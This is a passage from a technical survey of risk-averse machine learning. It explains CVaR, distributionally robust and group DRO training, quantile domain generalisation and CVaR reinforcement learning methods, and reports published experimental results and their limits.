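The VaR here is over alterations of a single input, and the outer average is over inputs. VaR is hard to minimise, so Robey and colleagues train on CVaR, an upper bound on VaR.

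In a simple setting, letting a classifier fail on a small fraction of alterations provably removes almost all the extra errors caused by a worst-case objective. Suppose there are two normally distributed classes in $d$ dimensions. A classifier that handles every alteration up to size $\varepsilon$ makes more errors than the best ordinary classifier, and this gap does not shrink as $d$ grows. If the classifier may fail on any positive fraction $\rho$ of alterations, the gap shrinks like $1/\sqrt{d}$. This is because only movement along the line between the class centres affects the classification. When $d$ is 10,000, a random alteration typically moves an input only about $\varepsilon/100$ along that line, whereas an attacker could move it the full $\varepsilon$.

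The table below shows accuracy in per cent on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. In the middle column, an image counts as correct if the classifier gets it right under at least 99% of random alterations.

| Training method | Unaltered images | 99% of random alterations | Deliberate attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 94.38 | 79.17 | 1.25 |
| Adversarial training (PGD) | 84.38 | 82.32 | 47.07 |
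| Probabilistically robust | 93.82 | 88.55 | 0.71 |

The method gives up about half a point of ordinary accuracy rather than ten, and handles random alterations best. Against a deliberate attack it does no better than average-loss training, because an attacker looks for the alterations it ignores. It therefore suits sensor noise but is a very poor choice for a spam filter. A smaller $\rho$ gives more protection against attacks but lowers ordinary accuracy further, so users must now choose $\rho$ and decide which alterations count as random, instead of choosing between the average and the worst case.

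The outer average has another drawback. Löhr and colleagues observe that, in objectives with this structure, low risks for most patients can offset a high tail risk for a few. Robustness to most alterations of each input therefore does not protect a small group for whom the model works badly.

### Working in most places

Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, apply a similar idea to domains, such as hospitals, that each have their own data distribution. Let $R_e(h)$ be model $h$'s mean loss in domain $e$. They minimise the loss that the model stays below in all but a fraction $\alpha$ of domains:

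$$\min_{h,\,t}\; t \quad \text{subject to} \quad P_e\big(R_e(h) \le t\big) \ge 1-\alpha$$

This is VaR across domains. Its advantage is that $\alpha$ is easy to interpret. Eastwood and colleagues suggest training a model on data from 100 randomly chosen US hospitals, then using it in all US hospitals. At each one, it should meet the bound with probability about $1-\alpha$. The size of the set now depends on how much hospitals actually differ, so the model does not guard against hospitals that could not exist. Eastwood and colleagues acknowledge that real domains are rarely independent draws, since hospitals share funders and suppliers, and that new hospitals may differ from existing ones.

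VaR still has its usual weakness, because at $\alpha$ = 5% one hospital in twenty may exceed the bound by any amount. Eastwood and colleagues also discuss replacing VaR with CVaR across domains, which amounts to group DRO with a cap on each group's weight.

The meaning of $\alpha$ also depends on having many domains. One experiment trained on just two, containing images of digits whose colour predicted the class with 80% and 90% accuracy respectively, while shape predicted it with 75% accuracy in both. In the test images, the colour rule was right only 10% of the time. Average-loss training reached 27.9% accuracy on these and quantile minimisation reached 71.4%, after every method was tuned on test-domain data. The tail fractions tried ranged from $e^{-100}$ to $e^{-1000}$. These are too small to interpret as a share of hospitals, so $\alpha$ only sets how cautious the training is, like the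 weight in a mixture.

Risk-averse training did not always worsen average performance. In a dataset of wildlife photographs with 48 cameras held out for testing, training at $\alpha$ = 1% reduced the mean loss from 1.31 to 0.99 and the worst camera's loss from 5.25 to 3.55. Eastwood and colleagues suspect that the test cameras were harder than the training ones, in which case the test involved the kind of shift that risk-averse training is meant to handle. On a dataset of molecules, the mean loss rose slightly, from 0.051 to 0.053, while the worst domain's loss fell from 16.04 to 7.16.

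### When the premium is worth paying

Kuhn and colleagues defend the worst-case criterion partly by citing evidence from psychology and neuroscience that many people dislike unknown probabilities. This may explain why such rules are popular, but people can dislike unknown probabilities more than is good for them.

A better defence is that some losses are irreversible. Suppose the gamble's bad outcome destroys a chemical plant. The plant has only a 37% chance of surviving 100 uses, and after an explosion there are no further uses over which to average the loss, so repetition counts against the gamble. An expected utility theorist would again assign the explosion a loss larger than 20 and keep minimising the mean. When people can't agree on that number, CVaR is a crude substitute, since at $\alpha$ = 10% it has the same effect on this choice as multiplying the loss by ten.

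Safety engineers sometimes set limits with F–N curves, which plot how often an accident may happen against how many people it would kill. Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, writes the limit as $F \cdot N^{a} \le k$ with $a$ at least 1, and argues that the acceptable probability of a catastrophe falls towards zero as AI systems become able to do more harm. At $a$ = 1, an accident that kills ten times as many people may happen a tenth as often. The expected number of deaths stays the same, so the limit is no more cautious than one based on the mean. At $a$ = 2, the accident may happen only a hundredth as often. Defenders of worst-case design therefore need an exponent above 1, and that choice rests on values rather than mathematics. With zero tolerance for catastrophe, the rule would also stop being useful, because every option, including not using the system, may have some catastrophic outcome.

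Accepting a certain loss larger than the gamble's expected loss is easiest to justify when the probabilities are in doubt. Suppose the 1% is a designer's guess, and the only evidence is 50 trials without a failure. A true rate of 5%, at which the gamble stops being worthwhile on average, would still produce no failures in 50 trials 8% of the time, so accepting the certain loss could well be wise. After 10,000 trials with 100 failures, a rate of 5% can be ruled out unless conditions change. A fixed $\alpha$ of 10% leads to the certain loss in both situations, although the second designer has much less reason to accept it.

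## Experiments on classifiers

Between 2018 and 2021, researchers tested tail-risk training on image classifiers, small language models and tables of personal records. This training often helped the worst-off groups when the model could not fit its training data perfectly, but the benefit often disappeared when it could. Theorists have since explained much of why this happens.

### Users who leave

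A speech recogniser that often misunderstands a minority accent may lose the users who have that accent. They then supply less data for the next version, which may understand them even less well. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, modelled this feedback loop. If group $k$ has $\lambda_k$ users and a mean loss of $R_k$, its size in the next round is

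$$\lambda_k' = \lambda_k\,\nu(R_k) + b_k$$

where $b_k$ is the number of newcomers and $\nu(R_k)$ is the share of users who stay, which falls as the loss rises.

Average-loss training can make this process unstable even when the groups start equal. In one example, the true value is −1 for everyone in one group and 1 for everyone in the other. The model gives all users the same estimate, and the loss is squared error. In each round, a share $e^{-R}$ of a group with loss $R$ stays. When the groups are equal, the estimate is 0, both groups have a loss of 1, and 37% of each stay. If one group is 1% above its equal share, the estimate moves towards its value, that group's loss falls, and the share who stay rises by about 2%. The imbalance grows by a factor of 3/$e$, or about 1.10, per round. A 51–49 split becomes roughly 57–43 after 20 rounds, and the estimate eventually reaches one group's value.

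As a remedy, Hashimoto and colleagues minimised the worst-case loss over a $\chi^2$ ball, which they found worked better than balls defined by other divergences. They set the radius at $(1/\alpha - 1)^2$ so that the ball contains the distribution of every group that makes up at least a fraction $\alpha$ of users. (A radius of $1/\alpha - 1$ is enough. Restricting the data to one group multiplies each case's frequency by at most $1/\alpha$, and these multipliers average one, so their average square is at most $1/\alpha$.) If every group's loss stays low enough in each round, no group's share falls below $\alpha$, and the guarantee carries over to the next round. The required loss depends on how users react to errors, which an engineer usually doesn't know.

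The first test was a simulation with two groups of equal size. One linear classifier was accurate for both groups, but the best classifier for either group alone did no better than chance on the other. With average-loss training, one group usually began to shrink after about 300 rounds of retraining, and the classifier became less accurate on it. With DRO, accuracy on that group stayed at about 80%.

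In the other experiment, which involved people, Hashimoto and colleagues used two training methods to build ten simple autocomplete systems from 366,361 tweets, in five mixtures of African-American English and Standard American English. They recruited 1,000 people online, each of whom retyped ten tweets in one of the dialects with help from one system, rated the experience from 1 to 5, and said whether they would keep using it. The researchers then put the answers into their model of user numbers. DRO raised the minority's median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 and the share who would stay from 70% to 85%, while the majority did slightly worse. A group with a constant inflow of $b$ and a retention rate of $\nu$ settles at $b/(1-\nu)$ users, so a lasting rise in retention from 70% to 85% would double the group's size.

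Nobody observed users leaving, because running the whole loop with real people would have cost too much. The participants also typed tweets in an assigned dialect, which they may not speak. Under DRO the minority were more satisfied than the majority, apparently because people valued help with slang more than help with common words. If so, the training loss was an imperfect measure of what users cared about. Hashimoto and colleagues consider the method unsuitable for decisions about loans, crime or admissions, where the high-loss cases it protects may not be the groups that have suffered discrimination.

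### A sampler and a learner

Engineers usually train a neural network in many small steps, each based on a random batch of examples. Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula for CVaR works badly with this method, as Curi, Levy and colleagues explain in *Adaptive Sampling for Stochastic Risk-Averse Learning* (2020). Only examples with a loss above the threshold $t$ affect the model. At $\alpha$ = 1%, a batch of 64 has a 53% chance of containing none of the worst 1% of examples. Any it does contain affect the model 100 times as strongly as in ordinary training.

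Their algorithm, Ada-CVaR, treats the problem as a game between a learner, which adjusts the model to reduce the loss, and a sampler, which looks for examples with high losses. By the reweighting theorem, the sampler may use any distribution over the $N$ training examples that gives none of them a probability above $1/(\alpha N)$. Each round has five steps:

1. The sampler draws an example using its current probabilities, which start out equal.
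2. The learner takes an ordinary training step on that example, without the factor of $1/\alpha$.
3. The sampler divides the example's loss by the probability of drawing it, which corrects for drawing some examples more often than others.
4. It multiplies the example's weight by the exponential of a small constant times that number.
5. It turns the weights into new probabilities and keeps each one below the cap.

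Training therefore begins like average-loss training and gradually shifts towards the hard cases. Curi and colleagues prove that, if losses lie between 0 and 1, the expected CVaR on the training data after $T$ rounds exceeds the lowest possible value by at most the learner's error plus a term of order $\sqrt{N \log N / T}$, where $N$ is the number of training examples. For 50,000 examples, $N \log N$ is about 540,000, so $T$ has to be much larger than that for this term to be small. The learner's error is small only if the learner can find a nearly optimal model for any weighting of the examples, which nobody can guarantee for a neural network.

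The appendices of *Adaptive Sampling for Stochastic Risk-Averse Learning* include the following results. Adult contains census records, Spambase contains emails, and CIFAR-10 is the set of small photographs described earlier. The tail loss is the CVaR on test data, at $\alpha$ = 1% for the first two datasets.

| Dataset | Training method | Accuracy | Mean loss | Tail loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Average loss | 85% | 0.32 | 3.13 |
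| Adult | Ada-CVaR | 85% | 0.37 | 1.95 |
| Adult | Standard CVaR formula | 71% | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Spambase | Average loss | 92% | 0.23 | 5.23 |
| Spambase | Ada-CVaR | 90% | 0.49 | 1.04 |
| Spambase | Standard CVaR formula | 81% | 0.49 | 1.15 |
| CIFAR-10 | Average loss | 94% | 0.24 | 2.49 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ada-CVaR | 94% | 0.25 | 2.36 |
| CIFAR-10 | Standard CVaR formula | 59% | 1.32 | 2.02 |

On Adult, Ada-CVaR reduced the tail loss by more than a third and kept the same accuracy. On Spambase, it cut the tail loss to a fifth but doubled the mean loss.

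In the earlier 80/20 example, minimising CVaR at a small $\alpha$ pushed the forecast to 50%. A model that forecasts 50% for everyone has a log loss of 0.69 in every case. The standard formula produced nearly this result on Adult, so it failed less badly than it seems. Ada-CVaR, with a tail loss of 1.95, gave a more useful model partly because it did not fully minimise the objective.

On CIFAR-10, Ada-CVaR outperformed average-loss training in the tail by about as much as results varied between runs. Curi and colleagues suggest that this can happen because, when a large network learns to classify every training example correctly, the mean and the CVaR of its training loss are both close to zero.

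### Networks that fit everything

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) studied this problem in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, using group DRO and three datasets in which an irrelevant feature usually predicts the right answer:

- Waterbirds has 4,795 training images of birds pasted onto backgrounds. Waterbirds usually appear on water, and only 56 images show one on land.
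- CelebA has 162,770 photographs of celebrities, and the task is to recognise blond hair. Only 1,387 show blond men.
- MultiNLI has 206,175 pairs of sentences, and the task is to decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Words like "never" usually go with contradiction, and only 1,521 pairs combine such a word with implication.

Each group is one combination of answer and irrelevant feature. During training, the algorithm keeps a weight for each group, raises it exponentially with the group's loss, and scales each training step by the weight of the example's group. This takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training.

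Worst-group accuracy is a model's accuracy on the group where it does worst. With standard settings, models trained to minimise average loss had a worst-group accuracy of at least 99.9% on the training examples in all three datasets, but only 41% to 66% on the test examples. Group DRO did little or no better on CelebA and MultiNLI.

Losses are never negative, so a group that makes up a share $s$ of the data has a mean loss of at most $1/s$ times the overall mean. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of their dataset, so if the mean training loss is 0.0001, theirs is at most 0.0086. A network that has almost minimised the average training loss has therefore almost minimised the worst group's too, and group DRO has little left to improve. The same reasoning applies to CVaR, which is at most $1/\alpha$ times the mean. The groups still differ in how well the network does on new examples.

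Sagawa and colleagues then stopped the networks from fitting the training data perfectly. They either strengthened the penalty on large parameters, by a factor of 10,000 on Waterbirds and 1,000 on CelebA, or ended training after a few passes through the data, which is called early stopping. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset | Setting | Worst group, average loss | Worst group, group DRO | Overall, average loss | Overall, group DRO |
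|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Standard | 60.0 | 76.9 | 97.3 | 97.4 |
| Waterbirds | Strong penalty | 21.3 | 84.6 | 95.7 | 96.6 |
| Waterbirds | Early stopping | 6.7 | 86.0 | 93.8 | 93.2 |
| CelebA | Standard | 41.1 | 41.1 | 94.8 | 94.7 |
| CelebA | Strong penalty | 37.8 | 86.7 | 95.8 | 93.5 |
| CelebA | Early stopping | 25.0 | 88.3 | 94.6 | 91.8 |
| MultiNLI | Standard | 65.7 | 66.4 | 82.5 | 82.0 |
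| MultiNLI | Early stopping | 66.0 | 77.7 | 82.8 | 81.4 |

Regularisation, the general name for such restrictions, helped group DRO but made average-loss training worse for the smallest groups. A network that cannot fit everything has to make errors somewhere, and the average suffers least if they fall on rare groups. Group DRO spreads them more evenly. The cost in overall accuracy was at most about three points. (A stronger penalty did not help on MultiNLI, so the table leaves it out.)

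Even with regularisation, accuracy on small groups was lower on new data than in training. On Waterbirds, the gap between training and test accuracy was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in the group and $C$ is a tunable constant. This raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%, although overall accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

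### Why the weights can stop mattering

The arithmetic above shows that a network that fits the data perfectly is nearly optimal for both objectives. Many networks fit perfectly, and *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under certain conditions, group DRO does not find a better one than training on the average loss does. The result covers every method that trains on a weighted average of the examples' losses, including group DRO and CVaR, even if the weights change at every step.

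The argument is simplest for a linear model with more parameters than training examples, trained on squared error:

1. Each training step changes the parameters by a weighted sum of the training inputs. The example weights affect only the coefficients in that sum.
2. The total change since the start of training is therefore always some combination of the inputs.
3. If no input is a combination of the others, exactly one such change makes the model fit every example.
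4. If the training error goes to zero, the parameters must converge to that solution, whatever the weights were.

For example, take a model with three parameters that all start at zero. One training example has input (1, 0, 0) and target 1, and the other has input (0, 1, 0) and target −1. Training can change only the first two parameters, and the only perfect fit it can reach is (1, −1, 0). Giving the second example 100 times the weight makes the model fit it sooner, but the final parameters are the same. Zhai and colleagues confirmed this with six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. Average-loss training, fixed reweighting and group DRO all converged to the same parameters.

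The result extends to neural networks because a sufficiently wide network changes so little during training that a linear model approximates it well. The difference between the predictions of the reweighted and the ordinary network then shrinks to zero as the width grows. For classification with a linear model and log loss, the parameters grow without bound, but their direction converges to the classifier with the largest margin, which keeps the nearest training examples as far as possible from the boundary. That classifier does not depend on how the training examples are weighted either.

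A penalty on large parameters changes the outcome only if it noticeably worsens the fit. With squared error, if the penalised network still reaches a training error below $\varepsilon$, its predictions differ from those of ordinary training by at most order $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. This agrees with Sagawa and colleagues' results on CelebA, where the penalty that helped group DRO also lowered its training accuracy from 100% to 95%.

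Several of the assumptions are strong. The theorem for wide networks requires every example's weight to settle at a value above zero, but CVaR gives no weight to cases outside the tail. The linear argument does not need this condition. The networks must also be far wider than practical ones, and training must continue until the error vanishes. On Waterbirds with standard settings, both methods fitted the training data perfectly, yet group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 17 points higher, which suggests that real networks can behave differently. Zhai and colleagues accept that early stopping can help on some easy tasks, but they doubt it is a general solution.

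Their theorem also suggests other approaches. The final model depends on the training examples and the starting point, so more varied data or better pretraining can change it even if reweighting can't. Another option is to change the loss so that the classifier keeps a larger margin for small groups.

### Classifiers that a divergence ball leaves unchanged

DRO might make no difference even with unlimited data, which would prevent a network from memorising its training set. Hu and colleagues proved that if the class of models is unrestricted and the true distribution is known, DRO with a divergence ball has a solution that makes the same yes-or-no predictions as the most accurate ordinary classifier. This holds for log loss and many other common training losses, which goes beyond their result for a loss of 0 or 1.

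To see why, suppose that 80% of patients with certain symptoms have a disease, but a classifier gives them a 40% chance of having it and so predicts that they are healthy. Its log loss is 0.92 for those who are ill and 0.51 for the rest. Raising the forecast to 60% swaps the two losses, so the higher one falls on 20% of these patients instead of 80%. The worst-case loss over a divergence ball depends only on how often each loss occurs, and it cannot rise when high losses become rarer. The swap therefore never makes the robust objective worse, and it makes the prediction correct more often. DRO may move a forecast of 80% towards 50%, as CVaR did earlier, but going below 50% does not improve the robust objective.

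The argument holds only if the model is flexible enough to change its forecast for these patients alone. In Hashimoto and colleagues' simulation, where a linear classifier could not improve for one group without affecting the other, DRO made a large difference. The argument also depends on people acting on whether the forecast is above 50%. A doctor who treats anyone with a risk above 10% might make different decisions after DRO.

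The argument does not apply to group DRO, because group DRO's worst case depends on which group each example belongs to. Suppose a photograph is too blurred to show what kind of bird it contains, but the background is clearly water. "Waterbird" is the best guess for the training mixture, but it would always be wrong if the whole population were landbirds on water. Group DRO takes that possibility into account.

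For finite data and limited models, including neural networks with a single output, Hu and colleagues prove only the weaker result mentioned earlier, that DRO acts like average-loss training with a steeper loss. At a solution of the robust problem, each case has a weight that depends on its loss, and the cases' weighted effects on the parameters cancel. We can build those weights into a new loss by making the original steeper wherever the weight is high. Average-loss training with the new loss could then stop at the same model, because the effects cancel there too. With CVaR, for example, the new loss is zero up to the threshold and rises $1/\alpha$ times as fast as the original above it.

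Hu and colleagues conclude that DRO, like ordinary training, will aim for the best classifier on the training distribution, but this is too strong for limited models. Two losses that lead to the same classifier when the model can represent anything may lead to different ones when it has to trade errors on some examples against errors on others, and the steeper loss may well lead to one that performs better on a minority.

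### Balancing the data instead

Engineers can also simply train the model on more examples from rare groups. Sagawa and colleagues compared group DRO with drawing training examples equally often from every group. They tuned each method separately, so the worst-group accuracies below differ somewhat from those above.

| Dataset | Average loss | Equal sampling | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
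| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

On the two image datasets, equal sampling achieved more than 85% of group DRO's improvement. It failed on MultiNLI, where it seems to have concentrated too much on the rarest group at the expense of others. Group size alone does not determine how much attention a group needs, because some groups are harder to learn than others.

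For convex losses, the group DRO solution always minimises the weighted average loss for some fixed set of weights, but finding those weights is as hard as solving the group DRO problem. For neural networks, such weights may not exist. In Sagawa and colleagues' counterexample with two data points, the DRO solution has a worst loss of 0.6, while every choice of weights leads to a worst loss of 1.0.

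Curi and colleagues also tested balancing the data. They made the originally rarer class nine times as common as the other in the training data and left the test data unchanged. On the Splice dataset of gene sequences, accuracy was 50% with average-loss training, 61% with balanced data, 84% with Ada-CVaR and 89% with both. Averaged over datasets, balancing and Ada-CVaR had closer accuracies. On the Adult dataset, combining them gave an accuracy of 51%, compared with 65% for either alone.

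Balancing can reduce accuracy when the population a classifier is used on is not balanced. In another test, the training data had a 1-to-10 imbalance and the test data 1-to-100. Ada-CVaR's accuracy on Adult was 94% without balancing and 40% with it.

### Outliers and the choice of α

CVaR's results on real data were less impressive than group DRO's. *DORO* (Zhai et al., 2021) attributed this to outliers, based on evidence from COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. CVaR and $\chi^2$ training were less accurate there than average-loss training, both overall and for the worst of four demographic groups, and their accuracy jumped up and down during training.

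The researchers then trained a model on average loss, removed the 200 cases with the highest losses, and repeated this five times. On the remaining 4,049 cases, both robust methods became stable and accurate. When the researchers flipped 20% of the labels, the robust methods deteriorated badly, while average-loss training hardly changed. Flipping the labels gives better evidence than removing cases, because the removal discarded a fifth of the dataset without checking whether any of those cases were errors. Many may have been people whose behaviour was hard to predict.

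DORO, which ignores the highest losses before applying a tail-risk objective, performed better than plain CVaR on the worst-performing group in all three datasets tested. One of these, CivilComments, is a collection of online comments that people have labelled as toxic or not.

| Dataset | Average loss | CVaR | CVaR with DORO |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 68.8% | 68.2% | 69.1% |
| CelebA | 53.9% | 66.4% | 72.2% |
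| CivilComments | 64.6% | 63.9% | 68.0% |

The CelebA figures come from 16 overlapping groups, so they are not comparable with Sagawa and colleagues' results. Plain CVaR's gain on CelebA came with a large drop in overall accuracy, from 95.0% to 82.8%. The paper reports that DORO also consistently raised average accuracy, but its $\chi^2$ version lowered it on CelebA, from 83.9% to 82.2%.

The best tail fraction was much larger than the theory recommends. The smallest CelebA group makes up about 0.8% of the data, but DORO worked best at $\alpha$ = 25%, roughly 30 times as large. Outliers could explain this. Zhai and colleagues guess that about 0.5% of the dataset is noise, which could fill more than 60% of a 0.8% tail but only 2% of a 25% tail. However, the theoretical guarantee for so small a group is almost worthless at $\alpha$ = 25%, so the guarantee does not explain the improvement on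 CelebA.

Li and colleagues later pointed out that the algorithm has no proof of convergence and can fail even at estimating a mean from contaminated data.

### Choosing a model with few minority cases

DORO does not use group labels in training, but Zhai and colleagues used them afterwards to pick the version of the model with the highest worst-group accuracy on validation data (data held back for comparing models). The choice of version matters because accuracy can vary widely during training. With CVaR on CelebA, worst-group accuracy had a standard deviation of 21 percentage points across passes through the data. Zhai and colleagues also tried selecting the model with the lowest CVaR, but the results were unsatisfactory, and they left selection without group labels as an open problem. Sagawa and colleagues also used group labels to decide when to stop training.

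*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) examined what happens when such labels are scarce. Delzer and Bender compared group DRO with several other corrections for image classifiers, using little data and very strong misleading correlations that were also present in the validation data. Minority groups had so few validation examples that choosing a model became unreliable. If a group has five validation images, a model with 60% accuracy on that group will score at least as well on them as one with 80% accuracy about 36% of the time.

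Methods based on explanations of the model's decisions generally outperformed group DRO and retraining only the network's last layer on balanced data. The most consistent was counterfactual knowledge distillation, which alters training images just enough to change the model's answer and uses the altered images to break the misleading correlation. This fits the theorem that adding new examples can change a network when reweighting the existing ones cannot. But Bender helped to develop counterfactual knowledge distillation, and the study applied group DRO to networks that had already learned the wrong feature, whereas engineers usually apply it from the start. The comparison may therefore understate how well group DRO can work.

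Shen, Lin and Wang (2026), in *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization*, automate the choice of robustness settings, such as how far the group weights may depart from equality. The lower level of their two-level method trains the network's last layer with a form of group DRO. The upper level adjusts the settings and the rest of the network to reduce the worst group's loss on validation data. One version also learns how much variation to allow within each group, and another infers missing group labels in the training data. Shen and colleagues report significantly better worst-group predictions when both the group shares and the data within groups shift.

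The method avoids training a separate model for every combination of settings, and its theoretical guarantee is comparable to that of an exhaustive search. But it still needs validation data with group labels. If a group has only five images there, the method could tune the settings to the peculiarities of those images.

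## Experiments with simulated agents

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to make a long series of decisions, such as those needed to drive a car. Unlike a classifier, which makes one prediction per case and learns from data that contain the right answers, the agent is usually not told which decisions were right. At each step, it observes the state it is in, chooses an action and receives a numerical reward. Its policy gives the probability of each action in each state. An episode is one run from start to finish, and the return is the total reward over the episode. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected return.

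Because higher returns are better, the negative of the return can serve as the loss. The CVaR of the return at $\alpha$ = 5% is the average return over the worst 5% of episodes, which a risk-averse agent tries to maximise.

### Learning only from failure

A policy gradient method runs a batch of episodes, then adjusts the policy's parameters $\theta$ slightly to make the actions in successful episodes more likely. Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, examine the standard version for CVaR, which Tamar and colleagues published in 2015. After a batch of $N$ episodes, it moves the parameters in the direction

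$$\frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{R_i \le q\}\,(R_i - q)\,\sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_{i,t} \mid s_{i,t})$$

$R_i$ is the return of episode $i$, and $q$ is the cutoff return for the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the batch. The inner sum runs over the episode's steps and gives the direction that makes its actions more likely.

The indicator is zero for every episode with a return above $q$, so at $\alpha$ = 5%, only about 20 episodes in a batch of 400 affect the update. The factor $R_i - q$ is never positive, so the update only makes the actions in the worst episodes less likely. Unlike a misclassified example, which comes with the correct label, a failed episode does not show the agent what would have worked. The episodes that could show this are among the other 380, which have no effect.

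Greenberg and colleagues call this "blindness to success" and demonstrate it in a small maze. The agent gains 16 points for reaching a target and loses one point per step, up to 32. The short path crosses a zone where, in 20% of episodes, a guard takes a random number of points, averaging 32. Crossing loses the agent 6.4 points on average, fewer than it would lose to the extra steps on the long path. But in the worst 5% of crossings, the guard takes about 76 points on average, so the long path has a much better CVaR.

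The standard CVaR method never learned the long path. Early in training, about 10% of episodes took it by chance, and the share rose to as much as 50% while the agent was learning to avoid the guard. None of these episodes was among the worst 5%. After about ten batches, the worst 5% usually consisted entirely of episodes in which the agent reached neither the guard nor the target and scored −32. Each of those returns equals the threshold $q$, so $R_i - q$ and the whole update are zero, and learning stops.

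Luck is unlikely to end the deadlock. Suppose a share $\beta$ of episodes has the same lowest return, and $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$. Learning resumes only if a batch happens to contain so few of these episodes that $q$ lies above the lowest return. Greenberg and colleagues prove that the probability of this within $n$ batches is at most

$$n\,e^{-2N(\beta-\alpha)^2}$$

With batches of 400, $\alpha$ = 5% and $\beta$ = 25%, the probability is below one in ten million even over a million batches. The proof requires many episodes to tie exactly for the lowest return. Such ties are common when rewards are whole numbers or losses are capped, but do not happen when returns vary continuously.

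### Two remedies that need each other

The first remedy is to introduce risk aversion gradually. The tail fraction starts at 100%, which is ordinary training, and falls steadily to $\alpha$ over the first 80% of the run, so successful episodes count early on. In the maze, this remedy alone led the agent to the short path, which has the best average return. By the time the tail fraction was small enough to penalise meeting the guard, the agent no longer tried the long path.

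The second remedy makes hard conditions more common in training. In the maze, the conditions are how often the guard appears and the size of the charge. After each batch, the method checks which conditions went with the worst returns and shifts the simulation towards them, while still drawing a fifth of the episodes from the original conditions. It corrects for the shift with importance-sampling weights. If it could sample exactly from the worst fraction $\alpha$ of episodes, the variance of the update would fall by a factor of at least $1/\alpha$, which would make up for the discarded data. Oversampling alone did not help in the maze, because the agent still learned only from its worst episodes.

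With both remedies, the agent learned the long path. Early in training it learned from nearly all its episodes, but the conditions in them were harsh enough to make the short path look bad.

The combination also worked in two larger simulations, both at $\alpha$ = 1%. In the first, a car follows an erratic driver who occasionally brakes hard. The combined method reduced the CVaR of the cost by 28%, kept a safer distance and avoided the rare collisions that the ordinary agent had. The standard CVaR agent had a worse CVaR than the ordinary agent, even though the ordinary agent did not optimise for it.

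In the other simulation, an agent rents servers to handle user requests, and demand suddenly doubles about once in 72 episodes. The ordinary agent kept four servers running and added more when needed. The standard CVaR agent ran eight at all times. The combined method kept five and added more during peaks. Its CVaR cost was 44% lower than the ordinary agent's and 17% lower than the standard CVaR agent's, while its average cost was only 7% higher than the ordinary agent's. Much of the extra expense that seemed to come from the standard method's caution therefore came from its failure to learn.

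Oversampling requires choosing which training conditions to vary and being able to control them. This is easy for a simulated guard but harder for the weather or other people's driving.

### Capping returns

Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025), in *Return Capping*, avoid this requirement. They keep every episode but replace any return above a cap $c$ with $c$. Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula explains why this works. For returns, it becomes

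$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R) = \max_c \Big\{\, c - \frac{1}{\alpha}\,E\big[\max(c - R,\,0)\big] \Big\} = \max_c \Big\{\, \frac{1}{\alpha}\,E\big[\min(R, c)\big] - \Big(\frac{1}{\alpha} - 1\Big)\,c \Big\}$$

For a fixed $c$, the best policy is therefore the one with the highest average capped return. If the cap in the maze is −20, an episode that reaches the target by the long path counts as −20 and one that goes nowhere counts as −32, so the agent can distinguish them.

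The correct cap is the VaR of the best policy, which nobody knows in advance. Mead and colleagues gradually move the cap towards the current policy's VaR, but never below a chosen minimum, such as a value slightly above the CVaR of doing nothing. Without a minimum, a policy that mostly fails would lower the cap to the return of a failed episode, and all episodes would count the same again.

They tested the method on a harder version of the maze, without the limit of 32 on the penalty for steps. The comparison included a CVaR version of PPO, a widely used policy gradient method that limits how far the policy changes in each update. The table shows how six training runs of each method ended.

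| Method | Long path | Short path | Never reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return capping | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO with CVaR | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Standard CVaR policy gradient | 0 | 0 | 6 |

Another test was a game with 16 tokens and six bets, each with an 80% chance of winning. Betting everything each time gives the highest expected total, about 268 tokens, but has a 74% chance of ending with none. At $\alpha$ = 20%, the standard CVaR method learned to bet almost nothing, although cautious betting has a better CVaR. Return capping beat both CVaR baselines.

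The results depend on the minimum cap. In both mazes that Mead and colleagues used, agents with the theoretically correct minimum settled on the short path, because they found it first and stopped exploring. A lower minimum worked better. In a simulated moon landing, the do-nothing minimum did not work consistently, so the researchers took the minimum from an ordinary agent, which they first had to train for 400,000 steps.

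### Learning from quantiles

Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, use the fact that CVaR is the average of VaR over all levels up to $\alpha$. They maximise

$$(1-\omega)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R) + \omega\,\frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha \mathrm{VaR}_\beta(R)\,d\beta$$

where $\omega$ is a weight between 0 and 1. The two terms are equal, so the objective is still CVaR, but the agent can learn the second term step by step. Suppose it is aiming for a return of at least 10 and has earned 4 so far. It needs at least 6 from the remaining steps, and it can estimate which level of its future returns that corresponds to. Every step of every episode helps to improve these estimates, including the steps of successful episodes. Luo and Delage have not proved that this part of the method converges from an arbitrary starting point, but they can reduce $\omega$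 to zero during training.

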